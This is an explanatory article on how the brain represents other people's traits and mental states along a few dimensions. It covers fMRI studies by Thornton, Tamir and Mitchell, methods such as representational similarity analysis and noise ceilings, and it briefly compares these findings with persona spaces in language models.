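# Low-dimensional neural representations of other people's traits and mental states, compared with persona spaces in language models

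## Traits, mental states and the brain regions that represent them

Person perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people form and use impressions of one another. In a typical experiment, participants might judge how much Bill Nye, who presents science programmes on American television, would like to learn karate. Hardly anyone knows what Nye thinks of karate, but most people who have heard of him can guess from their general idea of what he is like.

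In *Theories of Person Perception Predict Patterns of Neural Activity During Mentalizing*, Thornton and Mitchell (2018) scanned the brains of 29 volunteers while they made judgements about famous people. In each trial, a volunteer saw one of 60 names for half a second, then had a little over three seconds to read a statement, such as "would like to learn karate" or "thinks a firm handshake is important", and rate how well it fitted the person from 1 to 5. Each volunteer rated every name against all 12 statements, making 720 judgements. Thornton explains in *Using the brain to map our understanding of 'person-space'* that the researchers chose statements volunteers were unlikely to know the answers to, so that volunteers had to rely on their general knowledge of the person.

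Researchers want to know how the brain represents general knowledge about other people. One hypothesis is that much of this knowledge consists of a few quantities, such as how warm, competent or powerful a person seems, and that the brain's responses to different people vary along the same few dimensions. Researchers have since found similar arrangements of characters in language models. Each character corresponds to a list of numbers that the model computes while it writes in that character's voice, and a few directions in the space of these lists account for much of the difference between characters.

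### Traits and mental states

A trait is a lasting disposition that people attribute to someone, such as honesty or shyness. A mental state is a passing thought or feeling, such as anger, planning or exhaustion. Thornton, Weaverdyck and Tamir (2019), in *The brain represents people as the mental states they habitually experience*, separate the two by how readily they change: a smart person usually stays smart, whereas an ashamed person is ashamed only for a time. Some words can describe either, since a person can be happy this afternoon or happy by temperament. Others, such as "trustworthy", describe only traits.

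Psychologists have long disagreed about how deep the distinction between traits and states is. Some hold that a trait shows itself only in particular situations, which last seconds, minutes or hours, so a trait in action looks much like a state. Consistent with this view, when people report their feelings repeatedly over long periods, the average of those reports tracks how they describe their traits when asked once. The distinction still matters for interpreting brain research because experimenters usually scan the two separately. Participants in a trait experiment might answer questions about a specific person, such as Bill Nye, while those in a state experiment might judge whether running a marathon or looking after children all day would cause more exhaustion, without thinking of anyone in particular.

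### Voxels, activity patterns and the mentalizing network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons. The scanner gives one reading for each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, which in the karate experiment was a cube two millimetres across. An activity pattern is the set of responses across many voxels to one item, such as thinking about Bill Nye. Thornton and Mitchell estimated Nye's pattern from all twelve judgements about him, which averages out most of what was specific to karate or handshakes. Patterns carry more information than a region's overall level of activity, because thinking about two different people can produce the same average response but quite different patterns, just as two equally bright photographs can show different things.

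The mentalizing network is the group of brain regions that respond when people think about minds. It includes the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead; the medial parietal cortex, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back; the temporoparietal junction, on each side of the head where the temporal and parietal lobes meet; and the anterior temporal lobes, at the front end of the temporal lobes. Its name and borders vary between papers. *Sophisticated perspective-takers are distinctive* lists only the temporoparietal junction, the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, which is part of the medial parietal cortex. Thornton and Mitchell instead selected the voxels that responded most reliably to the 60 famous people. These 10,216 voxels, about 82 cubic centimetres, were mostly in the regions above and the lateral prefrontal cortex, above the temples. Their reliability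 shows that the tissue distinguishes one famous person from another, but not which differences between people it responds to. A region could in principle tell people apart by how well known they are.

One reason to expect the brain to represent traits and mental states in similar ways is that the same region deals with both. According to *The social brain?*, the medial prefrontal cortex becomes active when people follow a story about a character's false belief, answer a question such as "Is your mother talkative?", or report on their own feelings. Some causal evidence also links the temporoparietal junction to reasoning about mental states. Young and colleagues (2010) briefly disrupted activity in the right temporoparietal junction with magnetic pulses. Participants were then more lenient toward people who had tried and failed to harm someone, which suggests that they gave less weight to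 those people's beliefs and intentions.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues bears more directly on whether the brain represents traits along scales. It relies on repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain region to respond less to something it has just processed. The lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex responded less when two successive descriptions implied the same trait, such as honesty, and also when they implied opposite traits, such as dishonesty and then honesty. Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, interpret this as evidence that honesty and dishonesty lie on one dimension rather than in separate categories. This interpretation is reasonable, but the region might be registering only that both descriptions concern honesty.

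### People as points in a space

Placing a person at coordinates in a space means giving them one number on each of several scales, which are the dimensions, or axes, of the space. With two scales, such as warmth and competence, each person is a point on a flat map, and the same rules apply with five or more. Suppose that raters, on scales from 1 to 7, give a nurse 6 for warmth and 5 for competence, a family doctor 6 and 6, and a brilliant but rude surgeon 2 and 6. The nurse is then 1 unit from the doctor and about 4.1 units from the surgeon (the square root of 4² + 1²). Greater distance means less similarity, so if the brain uses such a space, the activity patterns for the nurse and the doctor should resemble each other more than either resembles the surgeon's.

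Coordinates are useful because they let an observer predict what a person will do in situations the observer has never seen them in. Conway and colleagues, who call their version Mind-space, illustrate this with a standard test of reasoning about beliefs. Sally puts a ball in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the ball to her own box. Participants are asked where Sally will look when she returns, and the correct answer is her basket. But if Sally is very suspicious, she may guess that Anne has taken the ball and look in the box first. To predict this, an observer needs to have placed Sally high on a scale of suspiciousness. The axes need not be independent. If suspicious people also tend to be aggressive, an observer can use Sally's suspiciousness to estimate how aggressive she is.

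Representing people on a small number of axes takes less evidence about each person, because there are fewer coordinates to estimate. Kim, Young and Anzellotti (2022) make this point in *Exploring the Representational Structure of Trait Knowledge Using Perceived Similarity Judgments*, and suggest that people may therefore represent strangers in fewer dimensions than they use for people they know. A small number of axes also leaves out a good deal. Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how a set of traits or states could encode a friend's birthday or the memory of a particular meeting.

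### Where the candidate dimensions came from

Brain researchers mostly borrowed their axes from existing psychological theories, which had been developed for quite different problems. The oldest line of work dates to 1946, when Solomon Asch showed that describing someone as "warm" or "cold" changed some impressions, such as how generous the person seemed, but not others, such as strength. Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan (1968) asked participants to group 64 trait words by which ones tend to go together. They analysed the groupings with multidimensional scaling, which places items as points so that the distances between them match the items' dissimilarities as closely as possible. Two axes fitted well. *Managing an Agent's Self-Presentational Strategies During an Interaction* gives example words for both. The social good–bad axis runs from words such as sociable, honest and warm to unsociable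 and cold, and the intellectual good–bad axis runs from intelligent and skillful to foolish and irresponsible.

Friendly and Glucksberg (1970), in *On the Description of Subcultural Lexicons*, used the same procedure with Princeton students. Fifteen freshmen and fifteen seniors sorted 60 cards, 40 with words from the 1968 list and 20 with campus slang, into piles that each described a real person they knew. Two dimensions were enough to describe the freshmen's piles, but the seniors' piles needed a third, Princeton social desirability, which separated "stud" and "faceman" (an attractive student who makes a good first impression) from "lunch" (a graceless one). The groups were small, but both sorted the same cards, so the extra dimension must have come from what the seniors had learned about Princeton.

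Susan Fiske and colleagues reached a similar pair of axes from the study of prejudice. In their stereotype content model, people judge social groups by warmth and competence because they need to know whether others mean well and can act on their intentions. Later work splits each axis in two. *Four Facets of Social Evaluation*, by a team including Koch, Smith and Fiske, reports five studies with 7,972 participants that validated a short measure of friendliness and morality, which make up warmth, and ability and assertiveness, which make up competence.

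Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) studied first impressions of faces. According to *The valence-dominance model applies to body perception*, 55 participants wrote down whatever traits came to mind when they looked at photographs, and 327 raters then scored faces with neutral expressions on those traits. The researchers reduced the scores with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of measurements varies most. The main direction was valence, roughly whether a person looks safe to approach, for which judgements of trustworthiness are a good proxy. The other was dominance, meaning physical strength or weakness. Valence alone accounted for 63.3% of the variance in the ratings, according to *Social face evaluation*.

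Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) studied what kind of mind people attribute to others. Their dimensions are agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel.

The Big Five, or five-factor model, comes from the words people use to describe personality. Its dimensions are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, used 57 scales with opposite terms at each end, chosen to represent common trait words, and found variants of the five factors in all seven data sets they analysed. Judgements about real people and judgements about how the traits relate as concepts gave similar structures, so the factors may partly reflect the meanings of the words rather than differences between people.

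The usual axes for emotions are valence, how positive or negative a feeling is, and arousal, how activated the person is. Rage and gloom are both negative and differ mostly in arousal. James Russell's circumplex model (1980), the best-known version, arranges emotion words in a circle around the two axes. Psychologists distinguish warmth from positive valence. For *Relations of social cognition with affective states*, researchers collected warmth and competence ratings for 2,650 words and compared them with separate ratings of positivity, negativity and arousal.

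These lists partly overlap. Sutherland et al. (2019) note that warmth corresponds to trustworthiness in faces and competence to dominance, and that the social and intellectual axes of 1968 are similar. The match is loose in places. For example, a bully can be dominant without being especially competent.

### Why ratings do not settle the matter

All of these theories rest on ratings, descriptions or judgements of similarity, so they leave open whether the brain uses the same dimensions. The researchers' own choices also influenced the results. Connor et al. (2024), in *Unconstrained Descriptions of Facebook Profile Pictures*, point out that Rosenberg and colleagues chose 39 of their 64 words to allow comparison with Asch's findings, and that Fiske's group picked 27 adjectives to measure warmth and competence. Oosterhof and Todorov began with free descriptions, but they dropped nearly a third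 of them when sorting the rest into categories, and they added dominance themselves because earlier work had emphasised it.

Connor et al. then had participants describe people in their own words instead of using a list of traits. They showed 1,000 Facebook profile pictures to 2,188 American adults, asked for three descriptions of each picture, and ran a factor analysis (a relative of PCA that allows the dimensions to correlate) on the 500 most common descriptions. It produced 14 factors, 13 of which were interpretable. These included sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness, as well as gender, age, race, stylishness, fitness and adventurousness. Profile pictures tend to prompt remarks about clothes and looks, so some of these factors probably result from using pictures and might not appear if people described a colleague from memory.

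Kim and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that PCA finds the dimensions that explain the most variance in a set of ratings, but a rating of someone's openness to experience doesn't show how much openness matters to the overall impression of that person. To test this, they measured how well differences on each of 13 traits predicted judgements of how similar two people were overall. The best predictors differed between famous people and strangers about whom participants knew only a single act, such as losing their temper at a barista. Ratings of the strangers' traits mostly followed whether the act was good or bad, although some structure remained after Kim and colleagues removed that influence.

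A dimension can explain much of the variation in neural responses but contribute little to what people say or do, because other processes have to turn the neural response into a judgement. Ratings and activity patterns are separate kinds of evidence, and researchers connect them mainly through two methods. Representational similarity analysis tests whether pairs of items with similar ratings also have similar activity patterns. Encoding models predict an item's activity pattern from its scores on the chosen dimensions.

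## How dimensions are read out of brain activity

Both methods start from activity patterns, which researchers must estimate from the scanner's signal. Blood oxygen peaks about six seconds after nearby neurons become active, and in Thornton and Mitchell's experiment with famous people, a new trial began every 5.3 seconds on average. The response to one person, such as Bill Nye, was therefore still under way when the next name appeared, so the researchers had to work out which part of the signal belonged to which person.

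### From the scanner to an activity pattern

Researchers separate the overlapping responses with a regression, the general linear model. For each person, they write down the time course they would expect from a voxel that responded to that person and nobody else, which rises and falls after each of that person's trials. For every voxel, the regression then finds the mixture of the 60 time courses that comes closest to the recorded signal. In symbols,

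Y = Xβ + ε

where Y is the recorded signal (a row for each moment and a column for each voxel), X holds the expected time courses, β holds each voxel's response to each person, and ε is noise. Extra columns in X absorb head movement and slow drifts in the signal. The row of β for Nye is his activity pattern.

Each voxel contains far too many neurons for fMRI to measure them individually, but patterns across voxels can still carry information. *Computational approaches to the neuroscience of social perception*, by Brooks, Stolier and Freeman, explains that the neurons that respond to one person or state may be spread unevenly through the tissue, so that each voxel contains a slightly different mix. The paper describes an experiment in which participants joined one of two racially mixed groups. A face-processing region responded more strongly on average to members of the participant's own group,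 whatever their race. In a second analysis of the same data, a classifier (a program that learns to sort patterns into categories) could still identify the race of a face from the region's pattern of activity.

Much of the brain has little to do with thinking about famous people, so researchers usually choose voxels before they compare patterns. Thornton and Mitchell selected voxels by reliability, setting the cut-off at the value that made whole patterns most repeatable. They did not use trait ratings to do this, so their selection should not favour one theory of traits over another. Skerry and Saxe (2015), in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, located the mentalizing regions in each participant with a separate task that compares stories about false beliefs with stories about misleading photographs. Researchers can also use a searchlight, repeating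 the whole analysis in a small sphere around every voxel.

### Representational similarity analysis

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) describes the steps of representational similarity analysis (RSA). Researchers first measure how different the activity patterns are for every pair of items (1,770 pairs for 60 people). A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for uncorrelated ones. Another is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between them. The researchers then compute a predicted distance for each pair, for example from the two people's ratings on warmth and competence, and correlate the predicted distances with the measured ones.

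Suppose four people have these warmth and competence scores: A (6, 6), B (6, 2), C (2, 6) and D (2, 2). Plotted on these two axes, they form the corners of a square. The table gives the distance between each pair and an invented neural dissimilarity.

| Pair | Distance on warmth and competence | Distance on warmth alone | Neural dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AC | 4 | 4 | 0.6 |
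| AD | 5.66 | 4 | 0.8 |
| BC | 5.66 | 4 | 0.7 |
| BD | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| CD | 4 | 0 | 0.6 |

Distances computed from warmth and competence together correlate with the neural dissimilarities at about 0.88. Either dimension alone gives a correlation of only 0.44, so the two-dimensional theory fits these data better.

With four people, however, even a correlation of 0.88 is weak evidence. A researcher can test it by shuffling the names on the neural side and counting how often a random order gives a correlation at least as high. Four names have 24 possible orders, and because the people form a square, 8 of those orders give the same correlation, so 0.88 would occur by chance one time in three. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 items for this test.

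They also recommend comparing only the order of the dissimilarities, because fMRI patterns may not differ in exact proportion to the underlying neural responses. For theories that predict many ties, they prefer Kendall's tau-a. This is the number of comparisons between two pairs (for example, whether A differs more from D than from B) that the theory orders correctly, minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of comparisons. Six pairs allow 15 comparisons. The two-dimensional theory orders 8 correctly and none wrongly, and predicts a tie in the other 7, so tau-a is 8/15, or 0.53. A more common version, tau-b, gives 0.78 because it adjusts for ties, which favors theories that make fewer predictions.

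Researchers usually compute the correlation separately for each participant and test whether the values are above zero across the group. To compare two theories, they take the difference between the two correlations in each participant and test that difference across the group. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, warn that correlations above zero are easy to obtain, because physically very similar items tend to have similar patterns in almost any system. Thornton and colleagues note that if they had tested only the theory that people represent others by traits, they would have found strong support for it, although a rival theory did better on every measure.

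A test across participants supports conclusions about new participants, but only for the same 60 famous people. To generalise to other people, researchers have to treat the 60 as a sample too. Treating the 1,770 pairs as independent observations makes p-values too small, because each famous person appears in 59 of them. Thornton and colleagues treated pairs this way in some of their analyses, though their tests across participants avoid the problem. Schütt and colleagues suggest bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples of both participants and items from the data to see how much the result varies. The simple version counts measurement noise three times. If participants contribute a variance of 2, items 3 and noise 1, the true total is 6 but the estimate is 8, so Schütt and colleagues subtract the excess.

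RSA correlations also tend to look small because distances correlate more weakly than the scores they are computed from. In simulations described in the blog post *Effect sizes from representational similarity analysis are too small*, the correlation between distances was roughly the square of the correlation between scores, so two dimensions that correlate at 0.70 give distances that correlate at about 0.49. The post does not include a proof, but the rule is exact for normally distributed scores if the distances are squared differences. The simulations used absolute differences, for which the expected correlation in this example is slightly lower, at 0.45. Taking the square root of an RSA correlation gives an estimate of the correlation between the underlying scores, but researchers interested in the similarities themselves don't need this correction.

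### Encoding models

To build an encoding model, researchers fit one weight per dimension for each voxel, plus a constant:

response = constant + w₁ × warmth + w₂ × competence

Suppose a voxel's response is 1.4 to A, 1.0 to B and 0.6 to C. The weights that fit these responses are 0.2 for warmth and 0.1 for competence, with a constant of −0.4. The model predicts a response of 0.2 to D, whom the researchers left out of the fitting. They can repeat this for every voxel to get a predicted pattern for D and compare it with the measured one. Actual studies need many more people than weights, because two weights and a constant can fit three people's responses perfectly.

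The comparison has to account for what all the patterns share. Every trial involves reading a name and thinking about a person, so even a prediction that was identical for everyone would correlate with D's real pattern. Thornton and colleagues, who reconstructed patterns by a related method, corrected for this by correlating each reconstruction with the right person's pattern and with those of the 59 others, and counting only the difference.

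Testing on new participants is stricter. Researchers first align everyone's brain images to a standard template, so that a given voxel covers roughly the same place in each brain. They then fit the weights on some participants and predict the patterns of the others. If they also hold out some of the people whom participants think about, a good score cannot come from fitting the peculiarities of particular participants or of the people they think about.

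Nili and colleagues compare encoding models with representational similarity analysis (RSA). Because an encoding model makes a separate prediction for each voxel, researchers can map where in the brain each dimension matters. RSA loses this detail, but it needs no fitting and makes it easy to compare brains with behaviour, other species or computer models. Standard RSA also gives each dimension a fixed weight, so a one-point difference in warmth counts as much as a one-point difference in competence. Researchers can use the weights of an encoding model to detect, for example, that competence has a larger effect. They can fit such weights in RSA too, as long as they test the result on data they did not use for fitting.

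### Principal components and the participation ratio

Researchers can apply PCA to activity patterns or to ratings, and Thornton and colleagues applied it to ratings. Online volunteers had rated the 60 famous people on 13 traits, several of which overlapped, such as warmth and agreeableness. PCA reduced these traits to three dimensions, which the researchers then tested against brain activity using RSA.

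PCA finds directions at right angles to one another, and each has an eigenvalue, the amount of variance along it. If the eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the total variance is 8, and the first two directions account for 6/8, or 75%, of it.

The participation ratio summarises how evenly the variance is spread:

participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

For the eigenvalues above, the ratio is 8² / (16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 64/22, or about 2.9. It would be 4 if all four eigenvalues were equal and 1 if one direction carried all the variance. The ratio does not require a cut-off such as 75%, but noise inflates it. Noise that adds 1 to every eigenvalue changes them to 5, 3, 2 and 2, which raises the ratio to about 3.4 even though the underlying brain activity is the same. The number of items also limits the ratio, since 60 people can differ along at most 59 directions.

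In neural networks, as in the trait ratings Kim and colleagues discussed, the variance a feature explains can be a poor guide to its importance. *Representation Biases* describes a small neural network trained to classify inputs by two features, one easy to compute and one hard. The network used both features in the same way to produce its answers, but one accounted for far more of the variance in its internal activity. PCA would rank that feature first, and RSA would mostly reflect it. If brains have similar biases, a dimension that explains little variance may still matter a great deal.

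### Noise ceilings and corrected correlations

Brain measurements are noisy, so even the true theory would not correlate perfectly with them. The noise ceiling is the correlation it would be expected to reach. Nili and colleagues estimate this ceiling from how well participants agree with one another. Correlating each participant's dissimilarities with the average of all participants gives an upper bound, which overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that participant. Correlating them with the average of everyone else gives a lower bound. *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* computes both bounds across the whole brain for 36 social concepts.

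A theory that falls well short of the ceiling is missing something. If the ceiling is low, better data would help more than a better theory. The ceiling calculation assumes that participants share one structure. If one participant admires Bill Nye and another finds him irritating, their patterns may differ for psychological reasons, but the calculation treats the difference as noise.

Some researchers report the ceiling beside the raw correlation. Others correct the correlation with an old formula from psychological testing:

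corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the correlation expected between two independent measurements of the same thing. To estimate it, researchers often split the participants at random into two halves, average the dissimilarities within each half, and compute the correlation, r, between the two averages. Because each half has fewer participants than the full group, they then use the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the full group's reliability. A correlation of 0.40 between halves, for example, implies a reliability of 0.57. The square root of that, 0.76, is the noise ceiling for the group average. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* repeated the split 100 times and averaged the results.

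With this correction, a theory that correlates only weakly with the neural data can still account for most of the reliable variance. Thornton and colleagues report that their best theory correlated with the neural similarities at 0.10 on average across participants, but they estimate that it accounts for 70.2% of the reliable variance. The first figure is an average of correlations from single participants, whereas the second comes from data combined across participants and corrected for noise.

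An example with invented reliabilities shows how the two figures can be consistent. Suppose that one participant's neural similarities have a reliability of 0.015 and the theory's predictions have a reliability of 0.95. A raw correlation of 0.10 then becomes 0.10 / √(0.015 × 0.95), or about 0.84, after correction. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance explained, which is 1% before correction and about 70% after. Averaging 29 participants would raise the neural reliability to about 0.31, and the same theory would then correlate with the average at about 0.45 before any correction. Skerry and Saxe reported a similar gap, with their leading model reaching a tau of 0.28 with the group's dissimilarities in one prefrontal region but averaging 0.08 with those of individual participants.

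Corrected figures depend heavily on the reliability estimate when reliability is low. If the single-participant reliability in the example were 0.020 instead of 0.015, the theory would explain about 53% of the reliable variance instead of 70%.

### Confounds, biased noise and ambiguous codes

RSA cannot separate two properties that divide the items in the same way. If A and B, the two warm people in the example, are entertainers and C and D are politicians, a region that responds only to occupation would have the same dissimilarities as one that responds only to warmth.

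Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, used simulations to show that two systems can easily score highly on representational similarity analysis (RSA) while classifying objects differently. They offer this as a reason why some image-recognition networks match the visual cortex well on RSA but fail to reproduce most findings from psychological experiments on vision. They want researchers to vary the images deliberately, so that competing explanations predict different similarities.

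Researchers can also test or control for competing explanations, but only the ones they think of. Skerry and Saxe had participants read short stories about emotional events, and compared their main theory with models based on word frequencies, reading ease, sentence complexity and emotional intensity. Thornton and Mitchell paired every famous person with the same 12 statements, so differences between the statements could not explain differences between people.

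Correlated noise causes a different problem. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure*, analysed a decision-making experiment with 16 conditions, some of which often followed certain others. RSA appeared to show that the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, grouped the conditions by the structure of the task. Running the same analysis on random noise produced similarities that accounted for 84% of the variance in those from the real data.

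The regression that separates overlapping responses can distort the similarities between the estimated patterns. When one condition usually follows another, their expected time courses overlap, and a burst of noise that makes one response look too large tends to make the other look too small. Cai and colleagues show that if the noise is independent from moment to moment, the errors in the estimated patterns have the covariance (XᵀX)⁻¹σ², where X contains the expected time courses and σ² is the variance of the noise. If two expected time courses correlate at 0.5, noise alone makes the two estimated patterns correlate at −0.5. Real fMRI noise also persists over time, which distorts the similarities further.

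Researchers can guard against this bias by varying the order of the items so that it does not follow the theory, or by comparing patterns from separate scanning runs, which have largely independent noise. Cai and colleagues' method estimates the similarities from the raw signal without estimating the patterns first, which greatly reduces the bias but does not remove it when the signal is very weak. In studies of famous people, this bias would favour a theory of traits only if people with similar traits also tended to appear at related times.

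Even accurately measured similarities between items do not determine how the brain encodes them. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that networks can represent the same inputs in ways that work equally well but have different similarity matrices. A mismatch between two systems' matrices therefore does not prove that the systems work differently.

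Different axes can also describe the same distances. Suppose the four people in the example keep their positions while the axes turn by 45 degrees. One new axis then runs from D to A, from an unfavourable impression to a favourable one, and the other separates warm but incompetent people from competent but cold ones. RSA gives the same result for both sets of axes because the distances don't change. An ordinary encoding model has the same limitation, because different weights on the new axes produce identical predictions. To favour warmth and competence over the alternative, researchers need further evidence, such as a region whose patterns vary with warmth but not with competence.

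## Mental states: rationality, social impact and valence

Thornton and Mitchell had used the same methods to study mental states before they scanned people thinking about celebrities. In *Neural evidence that three dimensions organize mental state representation*, Tamir, Thornton and colleagues (2015) tested whether the brain distinguishes states such as anger, planning and exhaustion along a few dimensions. They concluded that three matter: how rational a state is, how much it affects other people, and how positive or negative it is. Thornton and Tamir later called this the 3d Mind Model.

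### From 16 scales to four dimensions

Tamir, Thornton, Contreras and Mitchell (2016) listed 166 mental states and collected ratings of them on 16 scales from 1,205 people online. The scales came from earlier theories, including Russell's circumplex (valence and arousal), Fiske's stereotype content model (warmth and competence) and Gray, Gray and Wegner's theory of mind perception (agency and experience). Thornton explains in *Pop summary of Tamir, Thornton, Contreras & Mitchell (2016) PNAS* that these theories were not meant to complement one another, so their scales overlap. For example, raters who think that planning takes a lot of agency will probably also associate it with competence.

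PCA reduced the 16 scales to four dimensions that kept most of the information in the ratings. The four are uncorrelated, so knowing how positive a state is does not help predict how rational it is. Each dimension is a weighted mixture of the original scales, and the researchers chose its name to describe that mixture.

The rationality dimension runs from emotional states, such as fury, to rational ones, such as planning. Putting reason and emotion at opposite ends of one dimension is a substantive claim, because it places a state with a lot of both, such as carefully argued indignation, in the middle with states that have little of either.

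Social impact combines how intense a state is with how social it is. Thornton, in *Automatic social prediction*, gives love and envy as examples of high social impact. Love is pleasant and envy is not, which shows how this dimension differs from valence. Sleepiness would be near the low end, since it is mild and mostly concerns the sleepy person.

Valence is the same dimension as in theories of emotion. Peacefulness and affection are positive, and self-pity is negative.

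The fourth dimension, human mind, describes how uniquely human and how purely mental a state is. Imagination would score high and exhaustion low, because exhaustion involves the body and other animals also get tired. Apart from love, envy, peacefulness and affection, the placements here are illustrations based on the definitions, not published scores.

Arousal is not a separate dimension in the 3d Mind Model, though the intensity part of social impact probably captures some of it. The circumplex separates rage and gloom by arousal, while in the 3d Mind Model they would differ mainly because rage is more intense and usually has a target. Warmth and competence are not separate dimensions either, but this doesn't show that they are wrong as descriptions of people, since the ratings in this study were of states.

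### Sixty states in the scanner

Ratings show how people describe states when asked to use particular scales. To find out whether the brain organises states in the same way when people aren't given those scales, the researchers chose 60 of the 166 states for an fMRI experiment. In each trial, a volunteer saw the name of a state and two scenarios known to evoke it, and pressed a button to choose which would evoke more of it in another person. One trial paired embarrassment with "forgetting someone's name" and "laughing and accidentally snorting". Every state appeared 16 times, so each volunteer made 960 choices.

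Volunteers did not rate states on rationality or any other dimension in the scanner, and they did not learn the researchers' hypotheses until the experiment was over. Thornton argues that fMRI has an advantage over questionnaires here, because volunteers who want to be helpful cannot easily adjust their brain activity to suit a theory. The task could still have favoured some dimensions. Comparing two embarrassing moments means imagining how a person reacts to them, which may make emotional and social qualities more prominent than they would be in a task about how long states last.

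The researchers used a general linear model to estimate one activity pattern for each state and then correlated the patterns for all 1,770 pairs of states. They limited this analysis to regions sensitive to other people's mental states, which correspond to the mentalizing network. *How the brain represents other minds* (Dubois and Adolphs, 2015), a commentary in the same journal, describes a second version of the analysis that used a searchlight across the brain.

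The researchers then used each dimension to predict which mental states would evoke similar neural patterns. If valence matters, peacefulness and affection should evoke similar patterns because both are positive. If social impact matters, love and envy should evoke similar patterns even though their valence is opposite. The researchers correlated the predicted similarities with the neural ones and bootstrapped a 95% confidence interval for each correlation. The intervals for rationality, social impact and valence excluded zero, but the interval for human mind did not.

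This result does not rule out human mind as a dimension. Its correlation may have been too small for the experiment to detect, and an RSA correlation also depends on how widely the chosen items vary. A list with more bodily states, such as hunger, thirst and pain, would be a stronger test. There is some reason to expect an effect, because Bruneau and colleagues (2013) found that stories about physical pain and stories about emotional suffering evoke distinct neural responses.

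The scenarios are a more serious problem. Thornton and Mitchell later paired every famous person with the same statements, but different mental states cannot share scenarios in this way, because a scenario that evokes disgust will rarely evoke gratitude. Scenarios for negative states probably describe unpleasant events, and those for states with high social impact probably mention other people. Some of the similarity between two neural patterns may therefore come from what the volunteers read rather than from how the brain represents the states.

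Later experiments reduce this worry. *The representational structure of mental states generalizes across target people* describes three studies in which participants judged the mental states of targets including themselves, a close other and a distant other, based on either written scenarios or images. In brain regions associated with social cognition, the patterns for states were stable across both targets and formats. A region that responded only to the wording of the scenarios would not have produced this result. But images of embarrassing moments show the same kinds of situation that the written scenarios describe, so the experiments do not completely separate a state from the situations that cause it.

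### What 47% means

According to Tamir and colleagues, the three dimensions account for almost half of the variation in the neural representation of mental states. Thornton gives a figure of about 47%, which depends on corrections for noise and for the tendency of RSA to understate effects.

The second correction makes a large difference because the correlation between distances is roughly the square of the correlation between scores. If the predicted and neural similarities correlate at 0.47 after the correction for noise, the dimensions explain 22% of the variance in the similarities (0.47 squared). The estimated correlation between the underlying scores is the square root of 0.47, or about 0.69, so the dimensions explain about 47% of the variance in the scores. Either figure can be correct for the same data, depending on whether the question is about the similarities between states or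 the coordinates that produce them.

As with the famous people, the raw correlation behind a figure like 47% can be very small, so the three dimensions do not necessarily predict half of what the scanner records.

Dubois and Adolphs use an analogy with places to explain why a few dimensions might be enough. Places differ in altitude, temperature, humidity and many other properties, but we don't need all of them to know that standing on Mont Blanc is more like standing on Mount Whitney than like lying on a beach in Aruba. They call the study ambitious and point out that earlier work on the 16 dimensions had relied largely on theory and behaviour, so testing them against brain activity was new.

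They also report that the three-dimensional model fitted the neural data better than the older theories but did not reach the noise ceiling. Dubois and Adolphs' analogy with altitude helps to explain why. Altitude separates the mountains from the beach but is little help in telling Mont Blanc from Mount Whitney. Similarly, three dimensions can capture the broad similarities between states and miss differences that the brain consistently registers. Thornton accepted in his summary of the 2015 study that other important dimensions probably remained to be found.

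### Four datasets and 58 candidate dimensions

Thornton and Tamir returned to the question in *Cortex* in 2020 with a mega-analysis of four fMRI datasets from more than 113 participants. They analysed the data together rather than averaging the published results. Rationality, social impact and valence each predicted the similarity of neural patterns, even though the studies differed. This is better evidence than a single experiment, because a quirk in one experiment's materials is less likely to produce the same result in all four.

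The 2015 study could only find dimensions that its 16 scales covered, so PCA on the ratings would have missed any other quality by which the brain organised states. The new study also compared 58 candidate dimensions, including the original 16. According to Thornton, a model with three dimensions that reflect rationality, social impact and valence still best explained the neural similarities.

Choosing from a larger set of candidates makes a good fit by chance more likely. There are 30,856 ways to choose three dimensions from 58, and if researchers simply pick the set that fits best, some of its advantage will be luck. But luck would be unlikely to produce the same three themes that the 2015 study identified from a shorter list. Even a wider search cannot find a dimension missing from its list, and work based on more detailed features of emotional events supports a space with many more dimensions.

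Other researchers have found related dimensions under different names. *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* identifies dimensions of social desirability and affect, and also finds a contribution from language. The paper suggests that social desirability may be related to social impact, partly because the two involve similar brain regions. The match is uncertain, since envy has a high social impact but is not very desirable. Researchers name a dimension after seeing which items fall at each end, so two studies with different items can easily give different names to similar dimensions, or similar names to different ones.

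### Why the estimate rose to 80%

The three dimensions explained about 80% of the reliable variance across studies in the 2020 analysis, compared with 47% in the first experiment. These figures measure different things, so the difference doesn't show that the theory nearly doubled in accuracy.

| | 2015 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Brain data | One experiment with 60 states | Four datasets, more than 113 participants |
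| Candidate dimensions | 16 scales, reduced to four | 58 |
| Share explained | About 47% | About 80% |
| Share of what | Variation in the true dimensions behind the neural patterns | Reliable variance across studies |
| Corrections Thornton mentions | Noise, and the tendency of RSA to understate effects | Noise |

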